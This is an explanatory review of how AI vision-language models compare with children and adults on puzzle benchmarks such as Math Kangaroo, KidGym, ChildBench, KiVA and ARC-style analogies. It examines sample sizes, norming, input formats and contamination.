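On the full set of problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 67.1% and GPT-4o 43.7%. By 2025, the best VLM outscored nearly all the older participants and about 87% of the youngest. It never took first place, and it was still weakest on the problems for the youngest children, which have the most pictures.

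GPT-4o was tested in both comparisons, so its results help show how the two groups of children differ. Its accuracy was similar, at 42% and 44%. In the 2024 American competition it placed between the 17th and 46th percentile in grades 5 to 12, but in the Catalan one it placed between the 37th and 94th for roughly the same ages. The exams and scoring differ, but the main reason for the difference in percentiles may be who enters. Catalonia, with about eight million people, had more entrants in these eight grades than the United States had in all twelve. Catalan entrants are therefore probably much closer to ordinary schoolchildren, and a model that outscores most of them could still score below most American entrants.

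The highest published scores come from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They used all 168 problems of the 2025 competition, which they translated into English from a version from Albania. Models received each problem as a single image containing the text, drawings and options.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 94.9%, missing about nine problems. GPT-5.4 scored 92.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4%, but Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before GPT-5.5, scored 72.3%. In June 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded scores for Claude Opus 4.8 of 100% on the problems for grades 11 and 12 and 96.7% for grades 7 and 8.

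Dekoninck and colleagues still describe visual reasoning as a weak point. GPT-5.5 scores about as well on Math Kangaroo as on two competitions for talented high school students that people find much more difficult. The remaining mistakes are often on problems where a person would work directly with the image, and the researchers suspect that models lose some information by first putting the picture into words.

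No children's scores are available for these 168 problems. The highest average for any grade in SMART-840 is 70%, about 25 points below GPT-5.5's score, and differences between exam years are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Contamination could explain some of it, since the exam was a year old when GPT-5.5 came out. MathArena has retired its competition benchmarks, partly out of concern about contamination and partly because the top scores had become too high to separate the best models.

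The best models of 2026 therefore very likely do better on Math Kangaroo than the average entrant of any grade, including the first and second graders who were far ahead of the networks of 2022. A direct test would be easy to arrange. According to Math Kangaroo USA's *Math Kangaroo 2025 Statistics*, 53,562 children took the American exams that year, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of their answers with a current model's.

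## Benchmarks built from children's intelligence tests

Children sign up for Math Kangaroo themselves, whereas publishers of intelligence tests base their norms on a sample of children chosen to represent each age group. Several groups have built benchmarks for models from such tests or the ideas behind them, but hardly any of these benchmarks include children's scores.

### How a test is normed

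The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children covers ages 6 to 16. It has about ten main subtests, including defining words, repeating digits, copying symbols within a time limit and solving matrix puzzles. The publisher tested 2,200 American children for the fourth edition, released in 2003, with 200 children for each year of age. The sample matched the census in family background and region.

A child's raw score on a subtest is the number of points earned. The psychologist looks it up in a table for the child's age band, which is only four months wide, and finds a scaled score. Each age band has an average scaled score of 10 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3. In simplified form:

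scaled score = 10 + 3 × (raw score − average for the age) ÷ standard deviation for the age

Suppose seven-year-olds average 16 points on the matrix puzzles, with a standard deviation of 4. A seven-year-old who earns 20 points then gets a scaled score of 13. If ten-year-olds average 22 with the same standard deviation, a ten-year-old with 20 points gets about 8.5. The psychologist then adds up the scaled scores and uses another table to turn the sum into an IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Norms for Raven's matrices usually give a percentile instead, the share of the age group that scored lower.

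Norm tables apply only to children who take the test under the same conditions as the reference sample. A psychologist gives the Wechsler test to one child at a time, reads the instructions from a script, and times some subtests with a stopwatch. Raven's matrices usually have no time limit.

Older children start many Wechsler subtests partway through. If they solve the first two items, they get full credit for the easier ones they skipped. Otherwise, they go back to the easier items. The psychologist ends the subtest after a set number of failures in a row. The raw score is therefore based on the assumption that the child would have solved the skipped items and failed those after the stopping point.

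### Matrix puzzles from an open item bank

Items in Raven's and Wechsler tests are copyrighted, and publishers restrict access to them so that children don't see the answers in advance. Researchers who test models therefore often use similar puzzles from other sources. MaRs-VQA, a 2024 benchmark, has 1,440 images based on the Matrix Reasoning Item Bank (MaRs-IB), which psychologists released for free use in 2019. In the first comparison, 15 VLMs attempted the puzzles without training on them and did worse than people.

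The published data for MaRs-IB come from 659 adolescents and adults aged 11 to 33, so they can't be used to tell whether a model is ahead of or behind an eight-year-old. MaRs-IB scores also can't be converted into an IQ, because the item bank has no norm tables from a representative sample.

The models and people also took slightly different tests. People had up to 30 seconds per puzzle and eight minutes in total, while the models had no time limit. To finish all 80 puzzles in the bank, people would have had to answer one every six seconds, so the human average gives more weight to the puzzles they reached in time. The 1,440 images appear to be versions of these 80 puzzles with different shapes, colours and wrong answers.

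### A children's test taken by students

KidGym is a set of 12 small games on a grid. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) bases it mainly on the Wechsler scale for younger children but does not copy the subtests, because some require a child to handle blocks or draw symbols, and others measure processing speed, which in a model depends largely on its size and hardware. Working memory also differs between children and models, because a model can reread everything it has seen so far.

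KidGym replaces processing speed with "execution", the ability to follow simple instructions accurately. It replaces verbal comprehension with "learning", which includes sorting animals by a false rule such as "the faster the animal, the heavier it is". These changes are large enough that KidGym is no longer a version of the Wechsler test, though it draws on some of the same ideas.

No children took KidGym. The human figures come from university students aged 20 to 25, about 40 for each game and difficulty level, who played online in the same format as the models. They made very few mistakes, some of which they blamed on misclicks. The best of the nine models tested were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. These are GPT-5's success rates on five of the games.

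| Game | Random choices, easiest level | GPT-5, easiest level | GPT-5, hardest level | Students, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a picture of something familiar | 25% | 74% | 41% | 100% |
| Assemble an abstract pattern | 25% | 30% | 1% | 100% |
| Collect an exact number of items | 15% | 36% | 16% | 100% |
| Reach a diamond through locked doors | 38% | 97% | 11% | 97% |
| The same maze, with the diamond hidden after a first look | 5% | 62% | 1% | 93% |

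GPT-5 was nearly perfect on some other games, such as picking out items it had seen earlier. But it was barely better than chance at putting four pieces of an abstract pattern together, even at the easiest level.

In these results, leading models of 2025 did far worse than university students on several simple visual tasks. Nobody has tested six-year-olds on the same tasks. They might also assemble the pattern easily, but they might struggle with the false rule about animals or the hidden diamond.

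### Two five-year-olds

ChildBench is the only one of these benchmarks whose human score comes from young children. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) modelled its 5,346 questions on early education materials in *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*. The tasks include counting fruit, finding the odd one out, following tangled lines and working out the order in which overlapping shapes are stacked. The abstract compares a model's score of 52% with the 96% "achieved by 5-year-old children", but that 96% comes from only two children.

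The two children answered 100 randomly chosen questions with their parents present. Liu and colleagues counted a question as correct only if both children got it right. Under this rule, two children who each answered 98% correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would score only about 96%. But the paper doesn't describe what the parents did, so they may have only read the questions aloud, or they may have helped more. Some questions are hard for a five-year-old, such as predicting the shape of a piece of paper after it is folded twice, cut and unfolded.

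Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models not trained on ChildBench, with 45.8% on 500 questions after seeing one worked example for each. InternVL3.0-38B, an open model, scored highest overall, with 63.5% after training on 3,743 ChildBench questions. It had probably practised many of the layouts in the test, because most of the images come from 86 templates, but it still scored more than 30 percentage points below the children.

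Part of the gap depends on how the models received the pictures. On questions with several images, Gemini scored 19% when the researchers gave it the images separately and 54% when they combined them into one picture. A smaller trained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did better with separate images. The children's result makes it plausible that many five-year-olds would have beaten these models, but two children are too few to estimate an average for the age group.

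### Infant abilities and adult scores

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests models with 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, arranged by the stages of childhood development that Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed. The earliest stage includes object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, and the latest includes tool use. Models did worse on the early abilities than on the late ones, and the researchers concluded that the models lack the basic knowledge on which children build.

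The order of these abilities comes from earlier research on children, and the paper reports no children's scores on the new questions. Twenty workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the questions as a check, and the human figure probably comes from their answers. The researchers rechecked questions that people consistently got wrong, which may have raised that figure.

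The results table gives people 87.0% and the best model, OpenAI's o1, 74.9%, a gap of 12.1 points. The paper's text gives the gap as 15.9 points, which would mean that people scored 90.8%. Either way, o1 scored lower than people overall but higher on tool use, understanding intentions and sorting things into categories.

In the published scores, people averaged 84%, 86% and 87% on the three stages, from earliest to latest, while o1 averaged 70%, 71% and 90%. This supports the claim that o1 had an unusual profile, because people found the questions in each stage about equally hard.

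Li and colleagues deliberately made their questions harder than the tasks psychologists use with young children, arguing that the models' knowledge is comparable to that of educated adults. An infant can show object permanence just by looking for a hidden toy. In one kind of question, the model has to work out where a ball is after it disappears under a cup and the cups move around. People got only 88% of the object permanence questions right, so these questions must require more than an infant's understanding. o1's wrong answers therefore don't show that it lacked something every infant has.

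### What an age label supports

When nobody has tested children, researchers can report that a model failed tasks intended for children, or that it did worse than the adults who took them, but not that it did worse than children. Tasks can be hard for the age group they are aimed at, as Math Kangaroo was for first graders. Near-perfect scores from adults don't show how well children would do either, since six-year-olds might get 95% on the same task, or 50%.

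This matters more as models improve. When a model scores at chance on a simple puzzle, we can reasonably guess that most children who understand the instructions would do better, but when it scores 80%, we have no good way to guess whether a six-year-old would score higher or lower.

### Giving a model an IQ

Norm tables may allow researchers to compare a model with children without testing any children themselves, because the test's publisher has already done so. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten web-based subtests modelled on the Wechsler scale for children. A model takes them by clicking and typing in a browser while simulating a child of a given age. The researchers then use age-based norm tables to convert its raw scores into scaled scores and an IQ.

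They want to find out whether a model can adapt to a child's level, which would be useful in a tutor. They report that just telling a model to act a certain age doesn't do this reliably. But the conversion to an IQ has problems.

The subtests use new items because the Wechsler items are protected. In the earlier example, a seven-year-old who earned 20 points got a scaled score of 13 because the average for that age was 16. If the new puzzles are easier and seven-year-olds average 20 on them, the same 20 points should give a scaled score of 10. Child psychologists reviewed the new tasks, but finding the right average would require testing a new reference sample.

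A model also has no age, so someone has to choose which age's table to use. A raw score of 20 gives a higher IQ on the table for seven-year-olds than on the one for ten-year-olds. If a model ignored the instruction to imitate a child of a given age and always performed equally well, its IQ would fall as that age rose. If it perfectly imitated an average child of each age, its IQ would always be 100, and any improvement with age would appear only in the raw scores.

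Shen and colleagues keep the rule that ends a subtest after several failures in a row and the one that sends the test taker back to easier items. These rules save time with children because the items get harder in a fairly predictable order. But if a model finds different items hard, it may fail a few that children find easy and never reach later ones it could have solved.

Combining the subtests into an IQ makes sense for children partly because those who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. Models may not show this pattern. On KidGym, which scores abilities rather than Wechsler subtests, GPT-5 got 95 out of 100 for execution and 30 for planning, a difference that an average would hide.

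Using the original items and standard procedure would remove some of these problems. The model's score would then show how it ranks among the children, but the model might not have the same abilities as children with that score. Inferring that it does would also require measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in the same way in models and children. Interpreting a score expressed as an age requires the same assumption.

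### Looking for weaknesses without a child baseline

If the aim is mainly to find out what models do badly, many of these benchmarks' results are useful without data from children. The most informative comparisons in KidGym are between two versions of a task given to the same model. For example, all the models did worse at assembling abstract patterns than at completing pictures of familiar things, which suggests that they rely on naming what they see. For this purpose, the students' scores are enough, because they confirm that the puzzles are clear and solvable.

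Ye and colleagues also tested the counting game with pictures at different resolutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate at the easiest level rose from 14% at the lowest resolution to 54% at the standard one and 79% at the highest. Much of its difficulty was therefore in telling the items apart, which a comparison with children at only one resolution would not have revealed.

Li and colleagues also used 45 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair have the same wording, but the researchers changed one picture so that the correct answer is the opposite. A model that recognises a familiar scene and gives the usual answer will get the original right and the altered version wrong. Several models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but scored below chance on the altered versions, while people did about equally well on both.

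Diagnoses like these can still depend on the prompt. When Ye and colleagues asked o3 to write out its reasoning, its success rate on the hardest maze with a hidden diamond rose from 5% to 71%. They nevertheless report no substantial difference for o3 between the two prompts. On this game, o3's low score seems to have been due more to the prompt than to a fixed limit on its memory or planning.

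## KiVA and picture analogies given to preschool children

Developmental psychologists had found that three-year-olds can solve simple picture analogies, and Yiu and colleagues turned such analogies into KiVA (Kid-inspired Visual Analogies), a benchmark for children, adults and models. The 42 children tested were three to five years old, an age when few can read or have had arithmetic lessons, so schooling matters far less in KiVA than in Math Kangaroo.

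The pictures in KiVA show toys and household objects. Yiu and colleagues chose these because coloured grids and abstract matrices bear little resemblance to what people see in daily life or to the images in models' training data. Unfamiliar pictures are therefore unlikely to explain a model's failure on KiVA.

### One trial

Suppose the top of the screen shows three bowls and then two bowls. The solver first says what changed, choosing from options such as the number or the size of the objects. A solver who gets this right then says how it changed, for example that one object went away. Finally, the bottom of the screen shows three possible changes, each starting with three apples, and the solver picks the one that ends with two.

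A solver who gets the "what" question wrong skips the "how" question and goes straight to the pictures. The "how" score therefore covers only the trials where the solver named the right kind of change.

Chance accuracy is 25% on the "what" question, and 33% on the "how" question and the pictures. These figures exclude an extra option, "Doesn't apply". A solver who picked that option as often as the others would score 20% on the "what" question and 25% on the other two.

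There are five kinds of change:

- **Colour:** the object turns red, green or blue.
- **Size:** its height and width double or halve.
- **Number:** one or two objects appear or disappear.
- **Rotation:** the object makes a quarter turn or a half turn.
- **Reflection:** the object flips left to right or top to bottom.

These break down into 14 specific changes, such as "two objects appear", and KiVA has 100 examples of each.

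In KiVA, the new object always starts from the same state as the old one, so a child who sees three bowls become two can look for the picture that ends with two apples, without thinking about taking one away. A harder version, KiVA-adults, rules out this shortcut by starting with, say, four apples, so that the answer is three. In an earlier version of the study, ten children tried KiVA-adults and none reached a passing score, while adults chose the right picture 84 to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of change. But KiVA-adults also adds new angles, colours and multiplication, so we can't tell from the children's failure whether they solve the easier puzzles by matching the end state.

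### What the children, adults and models were given

Developmental psychologists reworded the two verbal questions so that a three-year-old could follow them. The 250 adults and the models got the original wording, because the simpler wording didn't improve their scores.

Excluding children who failed the practice item three times makes sense if the aim is to measure analogy, since a child who hasn't understood the game can't show that ability. But it also raises the average. Suppose 50 children start, eight are excluded, and the other 42 average 80%. If those eight would have scored 33% by guessing, the average for all 50 is about 72%.

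Some children probably also passed under this rule by guessing. If passing required only one correct choice among three pictures, a child who guessed at random on each try would pass within three tries about 70% of the time.

No rule excluded models from the results for poor performance. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, two open models that did no better than chance, stayed in the comparison, although a child who performed at that level might have been excluded after the practice item.

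The models had some advantages too. Their instructions called them excellent visual puzzle solvers and told them to think step by step. They attempted each trial three times, with the answer options in a new order, and their score was the average. Their choices were less consistent on the pictures than on the verbal questions. Children's consistency couldn't be measured this way because they attempted each trial only once.

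Yiu and colleagues also tried to improve the models' scores by showing them two solved examples, having them check their answers twice, and having them write code that described each change. None of this made much difference. The practice item given to the children is therefore unlikely to explain why they did better than the 2024 models.

### Results by kind of change

The models did best at identifying what had changed, and some beat the children at recognising changes in colour and rotation. They did worse at identifying how it had changed, and worse still at choosing the picture that completed the analogy. On that last task, the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, reached adult level only for colour and fell below the children on number and reflection.

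The earlier version of the study includes exact figures. It tested 20 children aged three to seven (average age 4.6), and its strongest model was GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 VLM. GPT-4V saw each puzzle as a single combined image. The columns for both verbal questions are calculated from the published percentages and count every trial.

| Change | "What", children | "What", GPT-4V | Both verbal questions, children | Both verbal questions, GPT-4V | Picture, children | Picture, GPT-4V |
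|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.7% | 100% | 88% | 98% | 95.1% | 73.5% |
| Size | 95.0% | 88.0% | 78% | 86% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| Number | 90.5% | 90.5% | 71% | 55% | 78.6% | 33.5% |
| Reflection | 75.0% | 95.3% | 68% | 56% | 80.0% | 34.7% |
| Rotation | 80.5% | 99.3% | 61% | 60% | 63.4% | 36.0% |

The verbal gap between children and GPT-4V is much smaller when every trial is counted than in the published "how" scores, which leave out trials where the "what" question was answered wrong. For reflection, the published scores are 90% for children and 58% for GPT-4V, a gap of 32 points. But children got the "what" question wrong on a quarter of the trials and GPT-4V on only a twentieth, so the gap over all trials is 12 points. Counted the same way, there is essentially no gap for rotation, and GPT-4V was ahead for colour and size.

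On the pictures, though, GPT-4V was far behind the children on every kind of change and close to chance on three of them. The layout caused part of this gap. When the researchers supplied the pictures as separate images, GPT-4V's score rose to 95.9% for colour, level with the children, and to 77.3% for size. It stayed at or below chance for number, rotation and reflection.

o1 also did better with separate images on colour, size and number, but not on rotation or reflection. Yiu and colleagues then took a tenth of the trials for the three hardest kinds of change and told the models the correct answer to the preceding verbal question. Knowing that the object had made a quarter turn, for example, did not help them much in finding the picture of another object making a quarter turn. So these models' trouble was not only in working out the rule. They also had difficulty recognising the same change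 in a new picture.

A vision model trained without any text solved some of the analogies, and it too did better on colour and size than on number, rotation and reflection. Language therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the models' errors either.

Adults got nearly everything right, so the researchers also looked at their response times. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4V made more errors on the changes that took adults longer, with a correlation of 0.78 for the "how" question and 0.63 for the pictures. Each correlation comes from only 14 points, one for each specific change, so the 0.63 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.87. Yiu and colleagues report a similar relationship between o1's errors and adults' response times.

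### Children without the verbal questions

Researchers can use the verbal questions to find where a solver goes wrong, but the questions may also help the solver. Yiu and colleagues checked this by giving 20 children the pictures without the questions, and these children were less accurate.

Asking a child what changed may help by prompting them to look for a change. Kroupin and Carey (2022) argue in *You cannot find what you are not looking for* that differences between groups in this kind of reasoning sometimes come only from what people tend to look for. A child who sees a red cup turn blue may be more interested in the cup than in its colour, and may do better once someone has asked about the colour.

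This doesn't make the main comparison unfair, because the models got the questions too. But the children's scores apply to the puzzles with the questions included, so if researchers give a model only the pictures, they should compare it with the lower score of the children who had only the pictures.

### How precise are the children's scores?

Each of the 42 children answered ten items, two for each kind of change, which gives 84 answers per kind. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of answers, the standard error is

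√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 75% accuracy on 84 answers, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 84), or 4.7 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 75% gives a range of about 66% to 84%.

But this formula treats the 84 answers as if they came from 84 different children. A child who understands rotation will probably get both rotation items right, so the second answer adds less information than an answer from another child would. To allow for this, we can multiply the standard error by

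√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of answers per child and r is the correlation between two answers from the same child. With two answers and a correlation of 0.3, the range grows from 9 to 11 points either way. If each child always got both items right or both wrong, it would be 13 points, the same as with 42 answers.

The correction matters more for the average over all ten items. The simple formula gives a range of 4 points either way for 420 answers, but an illustrative correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles it to 8. The study doesn't report the actual correlation.

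In the earlier version, the published standard errors match the simple formula, so they are probably too small. Even without a correction, the children's 63.4% for rotation has a margin of error of 15 points either way because it comes from only about 41 answers. GPT-4V's 36% is well below that range, so we can safely conclude that it did worse than the children. If a model scored 70%, we couldn't tell whether it was above or below the true average for children like these.

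The ranges also do not account for any differences between the children in the study and other children. Children took part only if their parents agreed, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

### The 2025 challenge

KiVA became a public competition in 2025, as a guest track in the workshop described in *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026). According to the KiVA Challenge's *Terms and Conditions*, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind ran the competition, and the test phase lasted from July to October. The competition included the original puzzles, a moderate level in which the new object starts from a different state, and a difficult level in which the new object differs in two features.

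*A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (Salvà Soler, 2025) describes the runner-up, a network with 22.7 million adjustable parameters, far fewer than a general VLM has. It scored 100% on the original and moderate puzzles and 95% on the difficult ones. The network turns each pair of before and after pictures into a list of numbers that represents the change, then picks the option whose list is most similar to the example's. It doesn't answer the verbal questions.

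This is better than any of the children did on average, but the network trained on about 1.3 million puzzles (20 rounds of 65,536), nearly all generated with KiVA's own code, while the children had one practice item. As with the networks trained on SMART-101, the score shows that a network can learn this type of puzzle, but not how well it would do on a type it had never seen.

Salvà Soler's network learned only from flat images and solved every original puzzle in the test set. This weakens Yiu and colleagues' suggestion that models struggle with number, rotation and reflection because they learn mostly from flat images and text, while children handle real objects. Experience with solid objects may help children, but these puzzles don't require it, perhaps because a network can learn to turn or flip a picture from pictures alone.

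### Has the gap closed?

The most informative later results for general VLMs come from *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues gave three models 700 KiVA puzzles without training them on the task. The last column shows the share of puzzles where the model got all three steps right.

| Model | What changed | How it changed | Picture | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
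| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 99.3% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 99.3% | 81.0% | 39.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 96.7% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 35.1% |

The 20 children in the earlier version of Yiu and colleagues' study chose the right picture about 81% of the time overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher, but with so few children the difference could easily be due to chance. The models also had three attempts at each step, which would have raised their scores if a success on any attempt counted.

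Das and colleagues don't report the results by kind of change, so we can't see directly whether Gemini overcame the problems with number and reflection. If the 700 puzzles were spread evenly over the 14 specific changes, five-fourteenths of them were about colour or size. Even with a perfect score on those, Gemini would have needed to get at least about 80% of the remaining puzzles right to reach 87% overall. With the same weights, children scored about 74% on number, rotation and reflection. Gemini has probably caught up with children on average across these harder kinds of change, although it could still be behind on one of them.

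Claude Sonnet 4.5 could nearly always say what had changed, but it chose the right picture barely more often than chance. When Das and colleagues gave each model a hint about the pattern in the example, which another step in their system had detected, Claude's picture score rose to 57%, while its "how" score rose by only one point. So some of its failures came from not applying a change it could already describe, and a prompt could partly fix that.

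KiVA has been public since 2024, and Das and colleagues warn that AI companies may have trained their models on it. Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving new puzzles to a model and a new group of preschoolers at the same time. They could make the puzzles with KiVA's code, which can apply the same changes to pictures of any object.

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) had Google's video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 draw the missing picture in KiVA puzzles instead of choosing it. The children did not draw their answers, so their scores are not a baseline for that task.

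## ARC-style grid puzzles given to children, adults and models

Computer scientist François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Solvers build the answer grid themselves instead of choosing from options as in KiVA, so a wrong answer can show where they went wrong. Most ARC puzzles have two to five example pairs, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that an object still exists after it moves.

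### One puzzle as a picture and as text

Here is a much smaller invented puzzle with a single example pair.

| Example, before | Example, after | New grid | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 🟦⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛🟦 | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ |
| ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ |
| ⬛⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛⬛ | 🟥⬛⬛ | ⬛⬛🟥 |

The blue square moves to the right-hand edge and stays in its row, so the red square should do the same. In digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, the top row of the example changes from `1 0 0` to `0 0 1`. The bottom row of the new grid is `2 0 0`, so the bottom row of the answer is `0 0 2`. Every other row in the puzzle is just three zeros.

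The picture and the digits contain the same information, but different things are easy to see in each. A model that gets the digits doesn't have to work out how many cells the grid has or which ones are coloured. But a person looking at the picture sees immediately which cells are above each other, while in the text of a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it are 30 numbers apart. Digits also have an order that colours lack, so a model could describe the red square as "the larger number", which wouldn't occur to a child looking at the picture.

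### Children at a science museum

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) considered ARC too hard for children, so they wrote two sets of eight easier puzzles for *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* Each puzzle has one example pair. The "Simple" set, for ages 4 to 8, has 3-by-3 grids and tests ideas such as colour and position. The "Concept" set, for ages 8 and up, has 5-by-5 grids and tests ideas such as inside and outside.

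Visitors aged 3 to 76 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam solved the puzzles on tablets after two practice examples. After excluding people who left more than two puzzles blank, the researchers had results from 144 people for the Simple set and 88 for the Concept set. Some children were in both groups.

The researchers also tested 43 language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, on puzzles written as digits, with one solved example. They excluded models that gave more than two unusable answers, which left 26 for the Simple set and 20 for the Concept set.

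| Puzzle set | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12 and over | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 17.2% | 49.8% | 73.9% | 80.4% | 33.2% |
| Concept | – | 56.2% | 74.0% | 64.8% | 11.9% |

The youngest children did not outperform most of the models, although the abstract reports that children and adults did. These children solved between one and two of the eight Simple puzzles on average, while the average model solved between two and three. The study has no separate adult score because its oldest group combines teenagers and adults.

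The models' average score also understates what the best AI of the time could do, because many of the open models were much weaker than GPT-4. But every model failed the same three of the eight Concept puzzles, so even the best model scored at most 62.5%. It therefore scored below the average for 9- to 11-year-olds, though it may have scored above the average for 6- to 8-year-olds.

The children's scores are less reliable than they would be in a laboratory. The room was noisy, the spoken instructions varied, and some parents helped even though the researchers had asked them not to.

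### Copying and other errors

The researchers sorted the wrong answers into four types. In the invented puzzle above, a solver who left the red square in the bottom left corner would make a copy error, because the answer repeats the new grid. Moving the square only as far as the middle would be a concept error, because the solver has the right idea but applies it wrongly. Laying all three given grids on top of each other, which gives blue squares in both top corners and a red one at the bottom left, would be what the researchers call a matrix error. They classed the remaining errors as "other".

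Copying was the most common error among children up to age 8 and quickly became rarer in the older groups. It was also common among the models, though rare among the GPT models. Models made many more matrix errors than people and hardly any concept errors. In one puzzle, some models seem to have subtracted one colour's number from another's (6 − 4 = 2), a mistake that only makes sense with digits.

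Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the digits may have encouraged such errors, but add that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4V, which also got the pictures, made many matrix errors. However, GPT-4V got the digits too, so they could have encouraged its errors as well.

They conclude that the models were in the early stages of learning to solve visual analogies. The copying is weak evidence for this, because anyone who has no better idea can easily copy. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of adults solving the original ARC puzzles, about a tenth of the adults' errors were copies, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for Claude 3.5. LEVANTE-bench compares all the wrong answers that children and models give, which is a better test of whether they make mistakes in the same way.

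### Letter puzzles for children aged 7 to 9

Psychologist Claire Stevenson, who worked on the museum study, also led a comparison of children, adults and models on puzzles made of letters instead of pictures (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024, *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*). For example, if `a b` changes to `a c`, then `g h` should change to `g i`, because the second letter moves one place along the alphabet.

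This test uses text, so it does not measure visual reasoning. The researchers chose text partly because models still had difficulty with visual analogies designed for children, citing KiVA as evidence.

The study tested 42 children from one Montessori school in the Netherlands, 62 adults recruited online and four leading models of 2024. All of them solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then similar puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented one that begins `* @ % ! ^`. In the invented alphabet, `* @` changes to `* %`, because `%` comes after `@`. They got each alphabet as an ordered list, so they didn't have to know it already.

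| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7–9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In December 2025, the University of Amsterdam publicised the study under the heading "Children score 67%, AI only 34%". The 34% is the four models' average on the symbols alone. They averaged 73% in the Latin alphabet, 11 points more than the children. More interestingly, the children did just as well in unfamiliar alphabets as in the Latin one, while every model did worse.

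One possible reason is that the models couldn't follow the order of a list of symbols. To check this, the researchers asked them which symbol comes one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so its drop from 68% to 46% on the analogies must have another cause. Llama struggled with the symbols on this simpler task too, so trouble following their order may explain much of its drop.

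The researchers also limited the models' replies to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for an answer but not for step-by-step reasoning. By December 2025 the leading models reasoned at length before answering, so the study is a poor guide to what they could do, even though the press release called the tested models "today's leading AI models".

### Right answers from unintended rules

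In the comparison by Beger and colleagues described earlier, o3 and adults had similar accuracy, but o3 more often gave a rule the puzzle's designers had not intended. The 480 puzzles come from ConceptARC, a simpler collection from 2023 with 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

Some of the unintended rules are possible only because the models received the colours as digits. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. People might also find such rules if they worked from digits, but Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested this.

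The researchers checked whether each answer grid followed from the model's stated rule, and in every setting it did in more than 90% of the cases they could assess. This makes the rules useful evidence of how the models found their answers, although a model could also find an answer another way and then write a rule to fit it. The rules also varied when the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, with only a little over half falling into the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) each time.

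Giving the models pictures instead of digits greatly changed the results. The last two columns are for models that could also write and run Python code.

| Model (2025) | Correct answers, digits | Correct answers, pictures | Correct answers, pictures and Python | Intended rules, pictures and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
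| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The adults saw the puzzles as pictures and scored 73%, so the closest comparison is with o3's score on pictures, which was more than 40 points lower. This gap exaggerates the weakness of o3's reasoning, because o3 stated the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid. Models often misjudged how many rows or columns a picture had, put objects slightly in the wrong place or confused colours. Python helped o3 because it could use image-processing software to read the grid. With pictures, accuracy therefore made the models look worse at the intended reasoning than they were, although it had made them look better than they were with digits.

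Scores also depend on how much work it takes to produce the answer grid. On puzzles about counting, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80% with digits and people scored 61%. On puzzles where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. The people's editing tool had a copy button, which probably made these puzzles much easier for them.

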